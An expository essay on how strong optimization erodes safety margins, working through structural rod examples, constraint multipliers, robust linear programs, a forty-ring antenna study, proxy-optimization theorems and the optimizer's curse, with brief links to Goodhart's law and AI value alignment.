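# Extremal designs and the erosion of safety margins under strong optimization

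## Design as optimization, and what safety margins are for

A design process that pushes hard on one objective, such as low weight, tends to produce a design that only just meets its stated requirements. Such a design has little margin for errors, unusual loads, or failure modes that the requirements left out.

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* makes the general claim that systems optimized for high performance in an uncertain world cope well with the disturbances their designers planned for, but are hypersensitive to design flaws and to disturbances nobody planned for. The claim is meant to cover power grids, computer networks and living organisms as well as machines. The effect is easiest to see in structures, because their objectives, requirements and failures can all be quantified.

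### The parts of a design problem

Martins and Ning (2022), in *Engineering Design Optimization*, a textbook, write a design problem in a standard form. Leaving out a few refinements, it is:

minimize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i

Here x is the list of design variables, the quantities the designer can change, such as the thickness of a plate. The function f is the objective, the quantity to minimize. (Maximizing a quantity is the same as minimizing its negative.) Each gᵢ is a constraint, a stated limit that the design must satisfy. A negative value means the design satisfies the limit with room to spare, and zero means it meets the limit exactly. The designs that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible set, and an algorithm called the optimizer searches that set for the lowest f.

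The evaluator computes f and the gᵢ for each candidate. It can be a formula, a simulation, a physical test or a learned model. It has to run without human help because the optimizer may call it many times; one comparison in the textbook reaches more than 32,000 evaluations. Engineers used to look at every draft and judge it partly by experience, but during an optimization run nobody looks at the drafts, and the optimizer uses only the computed values. People still choose the objective and constraints beforehand and inspect the result afterwards, and they often find that they must change the problem and run it again.

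Martins and Ning warn that an optimization algorithm will usually exploit any error in the problem statement or the underlying model. In their example, someone sets up a weight minimization problem without a minimum thickness, and the algorithm produces a negative thickness because that gives a negative weight. Any engineer would catch this error, but the errors that matter more are those that produce a reasonable-looking design.

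### A rod that carries 10 kN

A steel rod has to carry 10 kN, about the weight of a small car. The steel yields, or starts to deform permanently, at a stress of 250 N/mm². The only design variable is the rod's cross-sectional area A, in square millimetres. Weight is proportional to A, so the objective is to minimize A. Stress is load divided by area, so the constraint is 10,000/A − 250 ≤ 0.

The lightest permitted rod has A = 40 mm². Its stress is exactly 250 N/mm², and it has no reserve at all.

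With a safety factor of 1.5, the designer multiplies the load by 1.5 before checking the stress. The constraint becomes 15,000/A − 250 ≤ 0, and the minimum area rises from 40 mm² to 60 mm², which makes the rod 50% heavier.

The extra 20 mm² of steel protects against overload, weak material and corrosion. The thicker rod does not yield until the load reaches 15 kN. At 10 kN the stress is only 167 N/mm², so steel a third weaker than its specification still holds. Rust can remove 20 mm² of the section, which on a round rod is a layer 0.8 mm deep all the way round, before the rod is down to 40 mm², just enough to carry 10 kN.

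A single margin has to cover all three problems, though. Suppose the load is 20 percent higher than assumed, the steel is 15 percent weaker, and rust has removed 10 percent of the cross-section. Each change is modest, but together they leave a rod that yields at about 11.5 kN under a load of 12 kN.

The extra steel also guards against buckling, a failure the problem does not include. If the load pushes on the rod instead of pulling, a slender rod can bow sideways and collapse. Buckling depends on the rod's length and the stiffness of the steel, neither of which appears in the problem. For a perfectly straight round rod 18 cm long, with ends free to turn, the textbook formula puts the buckling load at 7.8 kN for the 40 mm² section and 17.5 kN for the 60 mm² section. (Real rods are never quite straight and buckle at somewhat lower loads.) So the lighter rod collapses under its working load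 despite satisfying every stated constraint, while the heavier one stands, although nobody added the steel to prevent buckling. At twice the length, the 60 mm² rod buckles at 4.4 kN, so it also collapses under the working load despite its safety factor.

### Three jobs of a margin

A safety factor is a ratio, here 15 kN to 10 kN. A safety margin is the distance between the condition a design is expected to meet and the condition at which it fails, here 5 kN. Aerospace engineers use the similar term "margin of safety" more narrowly. *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA document (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012), defines it as the load the part can bear, divided by the product of the expected load and the safety factor, minus one. This term can mislead, because the 60 mm² rod has a margin of safety of zero even though it can bear 5 kN more than the expected load.

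*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists what safety margins protect against in standard accounts of structural mechanics: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the part fails, failure mechanisms that may be unknown, and human error. For understanding optimization, these five can be grouped into three functions of the margin.

One purpose of safety margins is to cover known variation in loads and materials. Engineers can measure this variation and include it in the optimization problem. Robust optimization, for example, requires the constraints to hold for every case in a stated set of errors. But even known variation is poorly understood in the cases that matter most. Hansson points out that engineers often cannot tell from test data which of two probability distributions a material's strength follows, because the two are similar for ordinary samples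 but differ greatly for the rare, very weak ones.

A margin also covers error in the model. Hansson remarks that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is mistaken. On the first Space Shuttle flight, the pressure wave from the booster ignition had a higher frequency than engineers expected and matched a natural bending frequency of the orbiter. Inspectors later found a buckled strut. More data about the expected loads would not have revealed the problem, because the expectation itself was wrong.

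Only surplus strength or a separate barrier can help with failure modes nobody listed, such as buckling in the rod problem, because no constraint represents them. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and a risk analysis showing that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would keep the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) treat such analyses as a complement to safety factors, useful for setting priorities, but consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that cannot be assigned a meaningful probability.

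Engineers disagree about what the factor of safety is officially meant to cover. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, say that it covers loads beyond the design limit, the extra deflection those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They say it does not cover errors in the analysis or scatter in material strength. Raju and colleagues, at the same agency, say nearly the reverse, that it covers uncertainty in the analysis and ordinary variation in materials but not uncertainty in the external loads.

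It is odd that two NASA papers differ on this, and the difference matters in practice. An engineer who believes the factor is there for overload may trim it once the loads are well known, and so remove the only protection against a bad analysis. The extra metal protects against any of these problems, whatever the designer's reason for adding it. Zipay and colleagues indirectly accept this when they call it "serendipitous" that the factor happens to rescue a part with misdrilled holes. Much of the trouble with strong optimization comes from losing this kind of accidental protection.

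### How codes came to set the factor

Builders have always added extra strength as a precaution, but numerical safety factors are fairly recent. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine. In the following decade the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

For about a century, safety factors came from judgement. *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a NIST history by Bruce Ellingwood, who led the later reform of the American rules, describes the practice up to the 1960s. A code might require the computed stress to stay below 60 percent of the yield stress, which implies a factor of 5/3 and would give the rod about 67 mm². Nobody knew what risk of failure that left. The committees relied on past experience, which worked as long as technology changed slowly enough for them to learn from failures.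 Over the same century, the factors generally fell as formal calculation spread.

In aviation, the US Air Corps made a safety factor of 1.5 a formal design requirement in 1934, and it is still the legal default for airliners. NASA generally uses 1.4 for metal spacecraft structures. Raju and colleagues trace the 1.5 to an aluminium alloy of the time whose breaking strength was 1.5 times its yield strength. Zipay and colleagues reject this explanation and print a table of materials from the period that lists a ratio of 1.72 for plain sheets of that alloy. They say engineers settled on 1.5 because aeroplanes with about that much reserve strength were flying safely. Their account looks better supported, and under either account nobody derived the number from a calculated risk.

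In 1980, Ellingwood and three colleagues published load rules based on probability, which the American national standard adopted in 1982. The rules treat the strength R of a structure and the load effect Q as random quantities, and the structure fails when R is less than Q. Instead of using one overall factor, the designer multiplies each kind of load by its own factor and reduces the strength by another. Galambos explains in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* that one advantage is that the factors can reflect how accurate each theory is. For instance, the theory of beams is more accurate than the theory of columns.

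Someone still has to judge how small the probability of failure should be. Code writers mostly based this target on existing structures that society already accepted. *Hidden safety in structural design codes* (Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub, 2022) shows that the simple models in the codes often overstate loads or understate strength, which adds "hidden safety" beyond the official safety factors. Since the target came from existing structures, the official factors are adequate partly because of this hidden safety.

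In one set of calculations, an engineer replaces the European code's wind-load model with more exact methods, such as wind-tunnel tests and on-site measurements, but leaves the safety factors unchanged. The required design strength fell on average to 0.62 of its former value, and the average yearly probability of failure rose 4.2-fold. Multiplying the wind-load factor by a further 1.2 restored the old level of safety, with the required strength still only 0.70 of its former value. The exact figures deserve some caution because they depend on assumed error distributions, but the direction of the change is less doubtful. A safety factor reflects experience with structures designed by a particular method, so the same factor can provide less safety when the method changes.

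### Strong optimization, and the gap between proxy and goal

Optimization gets stronger as a search examines more candidates, or as it follows the objective further from any design that people have built and tested.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimization in AI, models optimization as ranking all the candidates by score and keeping only the top fraction α. Picking the best of ten corresponds roughly to α = 0.1, and picking the best of a million to α = 0.000001. Optimization grows stronger as α approaches zero.

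A design's distance from ordinary designs matters separately from the number of options tried, because a search that always takes the best next step can reach very unusual designs after few trials. Carlson and Doyle simulated a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Sparks fall mostly near one corner, and a spark that hits a tree burns every tree connected to it. Their algorithm added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected density of surviving trees. When the grid is nine-tenths full, each step compares only about a hundred options, out of an astronomical number of possible arrangements. The algorithm still reached yields above 0.9. The trees ended up in compact blocks separated by firebreaks, with small blocks where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare. But one stray tree in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next block. A randomly planted forest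 does worse on average but has no such weak point. Carlson and Doyle stress that this is a toy model, but in it high performance and fragility develop together.

This matters because the score is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of the goal. For the rod, the goal is that it should not fail in service, and the proxy is the smallest area that passes a stress formula. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

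Weak optimization can hide the discrepancy. An engineer who picks from five stock rods between 60 and 200 mm² won't discover that the stress formula omits buckling, because at 18 cm none of the five buckles. An algorithm that is free to go down to 40 mm² will immediately choose a rod that buckles and report it as the best design. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, makes the general point that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down until the optimization is strong enough to enter a different domain.

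Quantities that the score omits can also change a great deal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". It does not always do so. If the shape of the rod's section is free, the algorithm might return either a round bar or a strip 40 mm wide and 1 mm thick, because the two score equally, though the strip buckles at about one thirty-eighth of the load. The algorithm is pushed towards an extreme when the neglected quantity trades off against the objective, as resistance to buckling does against weight.

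Strong optimization erodes safety margins in five ways. Constraints become active, meaning the design meets them exactly. Selection favours candidates whose errors happen to make them look good, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. The search leaves the range where anyone checked the model. It also removes material that would be needed only under unlisted loads, and it makes separate failure modes coincide.

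## Why the best design sits at the edge of its constraints

A steel rod with a cross-section of 45 mm² carries the 10 kN load at a stress of 222 N/mm², below the limit of 250. It is not the lightest rod that meets the limit, because removing one square millimetre makes it lighter and raises the stress only to 227. Further cuts keep reducing the weight within the limit until the area reaches 40 mm² and the stress reaches 250.

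Suppose a design satisfies every constraint with slack, meaning that part of each limit is unused. If the constraint functions vary smoothly, any small enough change to the design still satisfies them all. If one of those changes improves the objective, the design was not the best one. So at an optimum, either the constraints block every improving step, or the objective has reached a minimum of its own, where no small step improves it. Weight has no minimum of its own above zero, so a search for the lightest design always ends at a constraint.

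### The price of a unit of margin

Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, give the standard conditions for an optimum. For a problem with m inequality constraints and no others, they are:

∇f(x) + λ₁∇g₁(x) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(x) = 0

λᵢ ≥ 0 and gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i

λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every i

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of rates at which a function changes as each design variable changes. Each constraint has a number λᵢ, called its multiplier. The first line means that, to a first approximation, any small change that lowers f also raises some gᵢ with a positive multiplier.

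The last line is the one that matters for margins. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so a constraint with slack must have a multiplier of zero, and only an active constraint can have a positive multiplier. In convex problems, where every local optimum is also global, a design that satisfies all the conditions is optimal. In other problems, a design can satisfy them without being optimal.

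For the rod, f is the area A, which changes at a rate of 1. The constraint function 10,000/A − 250 changes at a rate of −10,000/A², which is −6.25 at 40 mm². The first condition becomes 1 − 6.25λ = 0, so λ = 0.16.

Boyd and colleagues show that a constraint's multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable objective gets worse as the constraint tightens. For example, lowering the permitted stress from 250 to 249 N/mm² increases the cross-section of the lightest rod from 40 to 40.16 mm².

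The rate of 0.16 mm² of steel per N/mm² of permitted stress applies strictly only to the first unit of margin. In a convex problem, extrapolating from such a rate underestimates what a large margin requires, or at best gets it right. A safety factor of 1.5 on the rod lowers the permitted stress by 83 N/mm². At the initial rate, that would add 13 mm² of steel, but it actually adds 20 mm².

After a run, an engineer can use the multipliers to see where extra margin would worsen the objective substantially and where it would barely affect it. The optimization itself does not make this comparison. Extra margin on an active constraint always worsens the objective, and the objective includes no benefit from keeping the rod further from yielding, so the optimization removes any margin the constraints do not require.

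### Corners

The effect is strongest in linear programs, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear functions of the design variables. With two variables, the feasible set is a polygon. Designs of equal objective value lie along parallel straight lines. Slide such a line in the improving direction, and the last point of the polygon it touches is a corner, where two limits meet. (If the line happens to be parallel to a side, every point of that side ties for best, including the corners at its ends.)

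The same holds in higher dimensions. If the feasible set has corners and a best value exists, some corner attains it. At a corner of a problem with n variables, at least n limits hold exactly, counting simple bounds such as "this quantity cannot be negative". Many standard algorithms for linear programs move from corner to corner, so they return corner designs.

### When the optimum lies inside

Some objectives have a minimum even without constraints. Suppose x centimetres of pipe insulation cost $20x, and the heat lost over the life of the pipe costs $500/x. The total is lowest at 5 cm, where it is $200. If there is room for 10 cm, the limit is not binding, its multiplier is zero, and reducing the room to 8 cm does not raise the minimum total cost.

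Such a design also tolerates small errors well. Fitting 5.5 cm of insulation by mistake raises the total cost by less than half a percent, because the cost curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. The optimum lies inside the constraints because the objective includes the costs of both too much insulation and too little. Objectives such as weight, drag and material cost usually improve in one direction only. If a designer could put a believable price on collapse and add it to the weight, the optimal rod would also keep some margin.

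Slack can also remain for more mundane reasons. If rods come only in steps of 5 mm² and the supplier is out of the 40 mm² size, the lightest available rod is 45 mm² and happens to keep some reserve. One limit can also prevent the design from reaching another. If a handling rule required a cross-section of at least 50 mm², the stress constraint would have 50 N/mm² to spare, but the handling rule would be active. A search that stops early can also leave slack.

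### What an active constraint does to reliability

No evaluator is exact. If its errors in computing a constraint function are as likely to be positive as negative, a design whose computed value is exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of violating it.

When a design has no margin, a more accurate evaluator makes constraint violations smaller but no less frequent. Whether the constraint holds depends only on the sign of the evaluator's error, not its size.

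If five active constraints have independent errors and each holds with probability 1/2, all five hold with probability (1/2)⁵, about 3 percent. If the errors are normally distributed, a margin of three standard deviations reduces the chance of violating each constraint to 0.135 percent, and the chance of violating at least one of the five to about 0.7 percent. The table gives the chance that every constraint holds.

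| Margin on each constraint | 1 constraint | 5 constraints | 20 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% | 42% | 3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 98% | 89% | 63% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.9% | 99.3% | 97% |

Suppose the rod's computed stress has a standard error of 12.5 N/mm², or 5 percent of the limit. A margin of three standard deviations lowers the permitted stress to 212.5 N/mm² and raises the area to 47.1 mm². So 18 percent more steel cuts the chance of exceeding the limit from one in two to about one in 740.

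Real designs often break the assumptions behind these figures because errors tend to share causes. If one mistaken load estimate lies behind all five constraints, a design without margin will satisfy either all of them or none, and its chance of satisfying all five goes back up to one half.

The assumption about the shape of the distribution is riskier. The three-standard-deviation figure depends on the far tail of the normal curve, where engineers have the least data. If they know only the standard deviation, they can guarantee only that a constraint with this margin fails at most 10 percent of the time. According to *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), if errors are normal, a margin of k standard deviations keeps the chance of violation below e^(−k²/2), so about 5.24 standard deviations are enough for one in a million. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add that an engineer may use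 this approach only with strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that large ones are very rare.

The assumption of unbiased error is also optimistic. Because of the optimizer's curse, the best-scoring of many designs can have a more than 50% chance of violating a constraint.

### Ninety linear programs

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measured how small errors in the data affect the optimal solutions of 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection that researchers use to test algorithms.

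One of the problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387405, with weights such as −8.598819 and 717.562256. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that numbers like these presumably describe some technological process, and nobody knows them to seven digits. They assumed the untidy weights were accurate to three or four digits and let each vary by 0.01 percent. In the worst case, the standard solution then missed the requirement by 450 percent of the required value.

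The solution misses the requirement by about 105 units. Errors of 0.01 percent can add up to that much only if the terms of the sum, ignoring their signs, total more than a million. So when the data are exact, the solution meets a requirement of about 23 because huge positive and negative terms almost cancel.

Across the whole collection, they treated coefficients as exact if they appeared in equality constraints or looked like simple fractions, and applied random errors of 0.01 percent to the rest. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of its required value.

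Those 13 solutions are a minority, and the study had to guess which numbers were uncertain from how they looked. But the 50 percent threshold is very high. A solution that missed a requirement by 20 percent would not be among the 13, although a miss of that size is a failure in most engineering settings.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then computed robust versions of the vulnerable solutions. Protection against errors of 0.1 percent, ten times larger than those in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. They called this small loss surprising. The original solutions lacked this protection, yet their objective values were at most 1 percent better. An optimizer will choose an unprotected solution for any gain, however small, because the objective doesn't include protection.

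### An antenna with forty rings

The same authors' antenna study is a purer case because the errors arise in building the antenna. The antenna consists of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how much weight to give each ring's signal, and the antenna's response in any direction is the weighted sum of the rings' responses. The response must stay between 0.9 and 1 for directions within 13 degrees of the vertical. The designer tries to minimize the sidelobe level, which is the largest response at angles up to 70 degrees above the horizontal, where the antenna should pick up as little as possible.

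The optimal design has a sidelobe level of 0.018. But the weights correspond to physical devices, which nobody can build exactly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski multiplied each weight by a random factor within 0.1 percent of 1, repeated this 100 times, and found sidelobe levels between 97 and 536, at least 5,000 times the predicted level. The response in the main beam also left its required range, by as much as 1,338.

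They also computed two robust designs for errors of 0.1 percent. One satisfies the constraints for every combination of errors up to that size, and the other takes into account that random errors partly cancel.

| Design | Sidelobe level, no errors | With errors up to 0.1% | With errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust against random errors | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
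| Robust against every combination | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

Robustness worsens the objective much more here than in the linear programs. The better of the robust designs has a calculated sidelobe level 3.6 times that of the ordinary optimum. But nobody can build the ordinary optimum, whereas the robust design keeps its calculated level and tolerates errors 20 times larger than those it was designed for, with only a slight violation in the main beam.

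The large sidelobe again comes from cancellation. Without errors, the rings' contributions in that direction cancel to within 0.018. Errors of at most 0.1 percent can produce a sidelobe of 536 only if the absolute values of those contributions add up to more than 500,000. The original problem did not limit the size of the weights. The robust versions add an allowance for error to every requirement, and this allowance grows with the weights, so very large weights no longer help.

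A variant of the problem shows that a design can be this fragile without touching any constraint. Here the designer simply minimizes the average distance between the antenna's response and an ideal one, with no limits at all, so the optimum is a minimum of the objective's own, as with the insulation. The distance is 0.014 on paper and between 0.17 and 0.89 with errors of 0.1 percent. A robust version has a distance of 0.025 and keeps it even at 2 percent. An optimum inside the feasible set is therefore forgiving only if the objective is fairly flat around it, and cancelling weights make it extremely steep. The free variables are enough to cause trouble by themselves, if the problem says nothing about how large they may get. (Optimal trusses fail in a similar way under small loads that nobody specified.)

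### Quantities the problem leaves out

Russell remarked, without offering a proof, that an optimizer often drives the variables its objective omits to extreme values. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get what they ask for and not what they want. Writers on AI safety use the term "edge instantiation" for fulfilling a goal in such an extreme way.

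*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also begins with Midas, but it includes a theorem. It describes the state of the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. For a bracket, these might be lightness, strength, corrosion resistance and ease of inspection. A state is feasible only if it uses no more than the available resources, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The optimizer receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

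The theorem states that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound there. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose some omitted attribute, say corrosion resistance, is still above its lower bound at the end. Reducing it slightly lowers the total cost without changing the proxy, which does not depend on corrosion resistance. That leaves room to increase an attribute the proxy does count, say lightness. The new state is feasible and scores higher, so the search had not settled.

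The argument against slack, the unused part of a limit, also applies to a quality left out of the score. Any amount of that quality above its minimum uses resources that could raise the score.

The exchange requires a trade-off, though. There was none between the round bar and the thin strip, so the theorem's assumption about costs fails for that choice.

The theorem also does not establish that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say themselves that it "may not even be suboptimal". If the omitted attributes matter little, driving them to the minimum may be exactly right. Their second theorem tries to say when real harm follows. It has two conditions:

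- For any given level of value, the states that fit the budget and reach at least that level form a bounded set. (Mathematicians call such a set compact if it also includes its own boundary.) Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or bad.
- The lower bound of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, the true value eventually falls below any given level, no matter which attributes the proxy includes or what path the search takes.

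They illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. The true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, equally weighted, and no attribute can go below zero, the search ends with about 7.1 of each and zero of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the true value rose at first, levelled off and then dropped, and the same happened for every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy.

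### Neth's example

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that the second explains less than it seems to. His main example has two attributes, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither attribute is negative.

To make x as large as possible, the search must set y to zero. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64.

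Whether the search does harm depends on where it starts. The value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the search starts at x = 3 and y = 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at x = 2 and y = 2, even with y completely neglected.

Neither theorem determines the search's path, but a natural one leaves y unchanged until the budget runs out. If x and y both start at 2, x first rises to 4 and the value reaches 6. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and each further gain in x requires a larger drop in y. The last quarter of a unit of x reduces y from 2 to 0, and by the end y is falling 19 times as fast as x is rising. If x and y both start at 3, the value climbs to 6.58, very close to the best possible, before falling to 4.25. On this path, all of the harm comes in the final stage, when the score rises very little.

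The example also shows why the condition on lower bounds matters. With y bounded at zero, the value falls no further than 4.25. If y could fall to −10, the search would take it there to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and the value would drop to about −5.7. As the bound is lowered further, the value falls without limit, consistent with the second theorem. Optimization would therefore be ruinous if things could get bad enough, but whether they can has to be determined separately for each case.

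Neth also objects that the boundedness condition excludes cases it should cover, because it rules out any measure of value that has a floor. Suppose we pass x + y through an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and a search that starts at x = 3 and y = 3 does the same damage as before, but the condition now fails.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum in every feasible state with the highest true value, so optimizing the proxy can never reach the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Optimizing the proxy all the way must then leave things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance fails for the start at 2 and 2 but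 holds for the start at 3 and 3, because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25.

For engineering, Actual Balance seems the more useful condition because it concerns an existing design. It holds here if a part with no reserve against corrosion would be worse than the current part, however light it became. That will often be true when the current design is mature, since mature designs carry reserves that nobody wrote down. It may well be false for a crude first draft, in which case optimizing an incomplete proxy can be worthwhile.

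Even with these repairs, the results concern only where the search ends up. They don't establish how soon the value starts to fall, and a search that stops early may never reach that point. The model also leaves out uncertainty, so it can't show how likely an omitted attribute is to matter.

### Freezing or adding the missing quantity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm disappears if the search must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy ranks the remaining states correctly. In Neth's example, a search that cannot change y stops at 6.58 from the better start and at 6 from the worse one. In practice, though, someone can hold a quantity constant only if they know it exists and can measure it, and Neth points out that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about.

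The other remedy is to add the missing attribute to the objective, but the result then depends on its weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that for every state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, some such proxy ranks that state highest. In one of their examples, an automated restaurant whose objective rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction still sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

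In Neth's example, a proxy of 20x + y sends the search to y = 0, just as if the proxy left out y. Only a large error has this effect. With a proxy of 2x + y, which overrates x by a factor of two, the search ends at a true value of 6.47, compared with the best possible 6.64. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist, and that their model doesn't estimate how often a training process would produce one.

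## Why the best-scoring design is worse than its score

An evaluator can be unbiased for every design and still overrate the winner, because the optimizer picks the design with the highest score, and a design is more likely to score highest if its error is favourable.

Suppose n designs have true values μ₁, …, μₙ, where higher is better. The evaluator estimates each value as Vᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ averages zero. The optimizer picks the design k with the largest estimate. The disappointment is Vₖ − μₖ, the amount by which the chosen design falls short of its estimate.

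James Smith and Robert Winkler proved in 2006 that the expected disappointment is never negative, and they named the effect the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short version of the proof. Let m be the design that is truly best. Then:

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₖ − μₘ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

The first step holds because no design has a true value above μₘ, and the second because Vₖ is the largest estimate. The last expression is the error in design m's estimate. The estimates don't affect which design is truly best, so this error averages zero, and the disappointment averages at least zero. It averages more than zero whenever the errors have some chance of putting another design first.

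Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. The excess grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

| Equal options compared | 3 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, in standard deviations | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 4.86 |

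Suppose a set of brackets all fail at 10 kN, and the simulation that computes their strength has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 kN. The highest computed strength averages 10.4 kN among three brackets and 11.9 kN among 10,000, but the selected bracket still fails at 10 kN in both cases.

Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse, because the option with the highest score is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* replaced the figures they had first published for this case, which came from a faulty simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment for three options is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, up from 0.05. The curse therefore weakens more slowly than they first reported as the differences grow. The late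 stages of a design search are close to the worst case, because the optimizer is mostly comparing designs that hardly differ.

It still makes sense to pick the highest-scoring design, but its score is an over-optimistic estimate, as Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*. He and two colleagues independently found the same bias in 2007, in decision trees with a separate choice on each branch. Averaging over the branches doesn't remove the bias, because every choice adds to it in the same direction.

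The same thing happens when engineers add up the estimated weights of optimized parts. Suppose an assembly has 100 parts, each chosen for the lowest estimated weight among ten variants that actually weigh the same, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 grams. If the variants were chosen at random, the errors would mostly cancel and the total would be off by about 100 grams. Choosing the lowest estimates makes the assembly on average 1.54 kg heavier than its estimate.

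### A search among unsafe designs

The curse matters more for safety when the evaluator checks designs against a limit. Suppose a search examines 1,000 brackets, all of them unsafe. The stress limit is 250 N/mm², and the simulation has independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 12.5, as for the rod.

If the true stress in each bracket is 275, two standard deviations past the limit, each has a 2.3 percent chance of passing, so about 23 of the 1,000 pass by luck. At 287.5, three standard deviations past, each bracket passes with probability 0.00135, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 74 percent. At 300, the chance that at least one passes is about 3 percent.

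The table gives the chance that at least one unsafe design passes.

| True stress (limit 250) | 1 design | 1,000 designs | 1,000,000 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | 2.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 287.5 | 0.13% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 0.003% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 312.5 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 25% |

One wrongly passed bracket can decide the outcome. The optimizer returns the lightest bracket that passes. If it chooses among the 1,000 brackets at 287.5 and any number of heavier, sound ones, it returns an unsafe bracket 74 percent of the time. Yet an engineer who tested the simulation on individual brackets at that stress would find that it wrongly passes only one in 740.

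Searching through many designs also erodes a safety margin. A margin of three standard deviations rejects all but one in 740 of the designs that are truly at the limit, but a search through 1,000 such designs has a 74 percent chance of finding one that passes. Reducing that chance to one in 740 requires a margin of about 4.7 standard deviations, or about 6 for a search through a million designs. That increase is fairly modest, provided the errors are still normally distributed that far out.

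### Errors that the designs share

So far we have assumed that each design's error is independent. In practice the estimates often share an input, such as the assumed load or the stiffness of the material, so their errors can be correlated. Smith and Winkler illustrate the difference this makes with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the optimizer then picks an overestimated option. If the two estimates always err together, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and its error averages zero.

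Correlation between errors weakens the curse, because selection can act only on differences between designs and a shared error creates none. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected disappointment among equal designs is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For the 1,000 brackets at 287.5 N/mm², the chance that at least one passes falls from 74 percent with independent errors to about 17 percent at ρ = 0.5. If the error is the same for all 1,000, they either all pass or all fail, and the chance that they pass is 0.13 percent.

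A shared bias is more dangerous because it doesn't average out. Suppose someone entered too small a load, so the simulation understates every stress by 37.5 N/mm². About 500 of the 1,000 brackets now pass. The ranking of the designs stays the same, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

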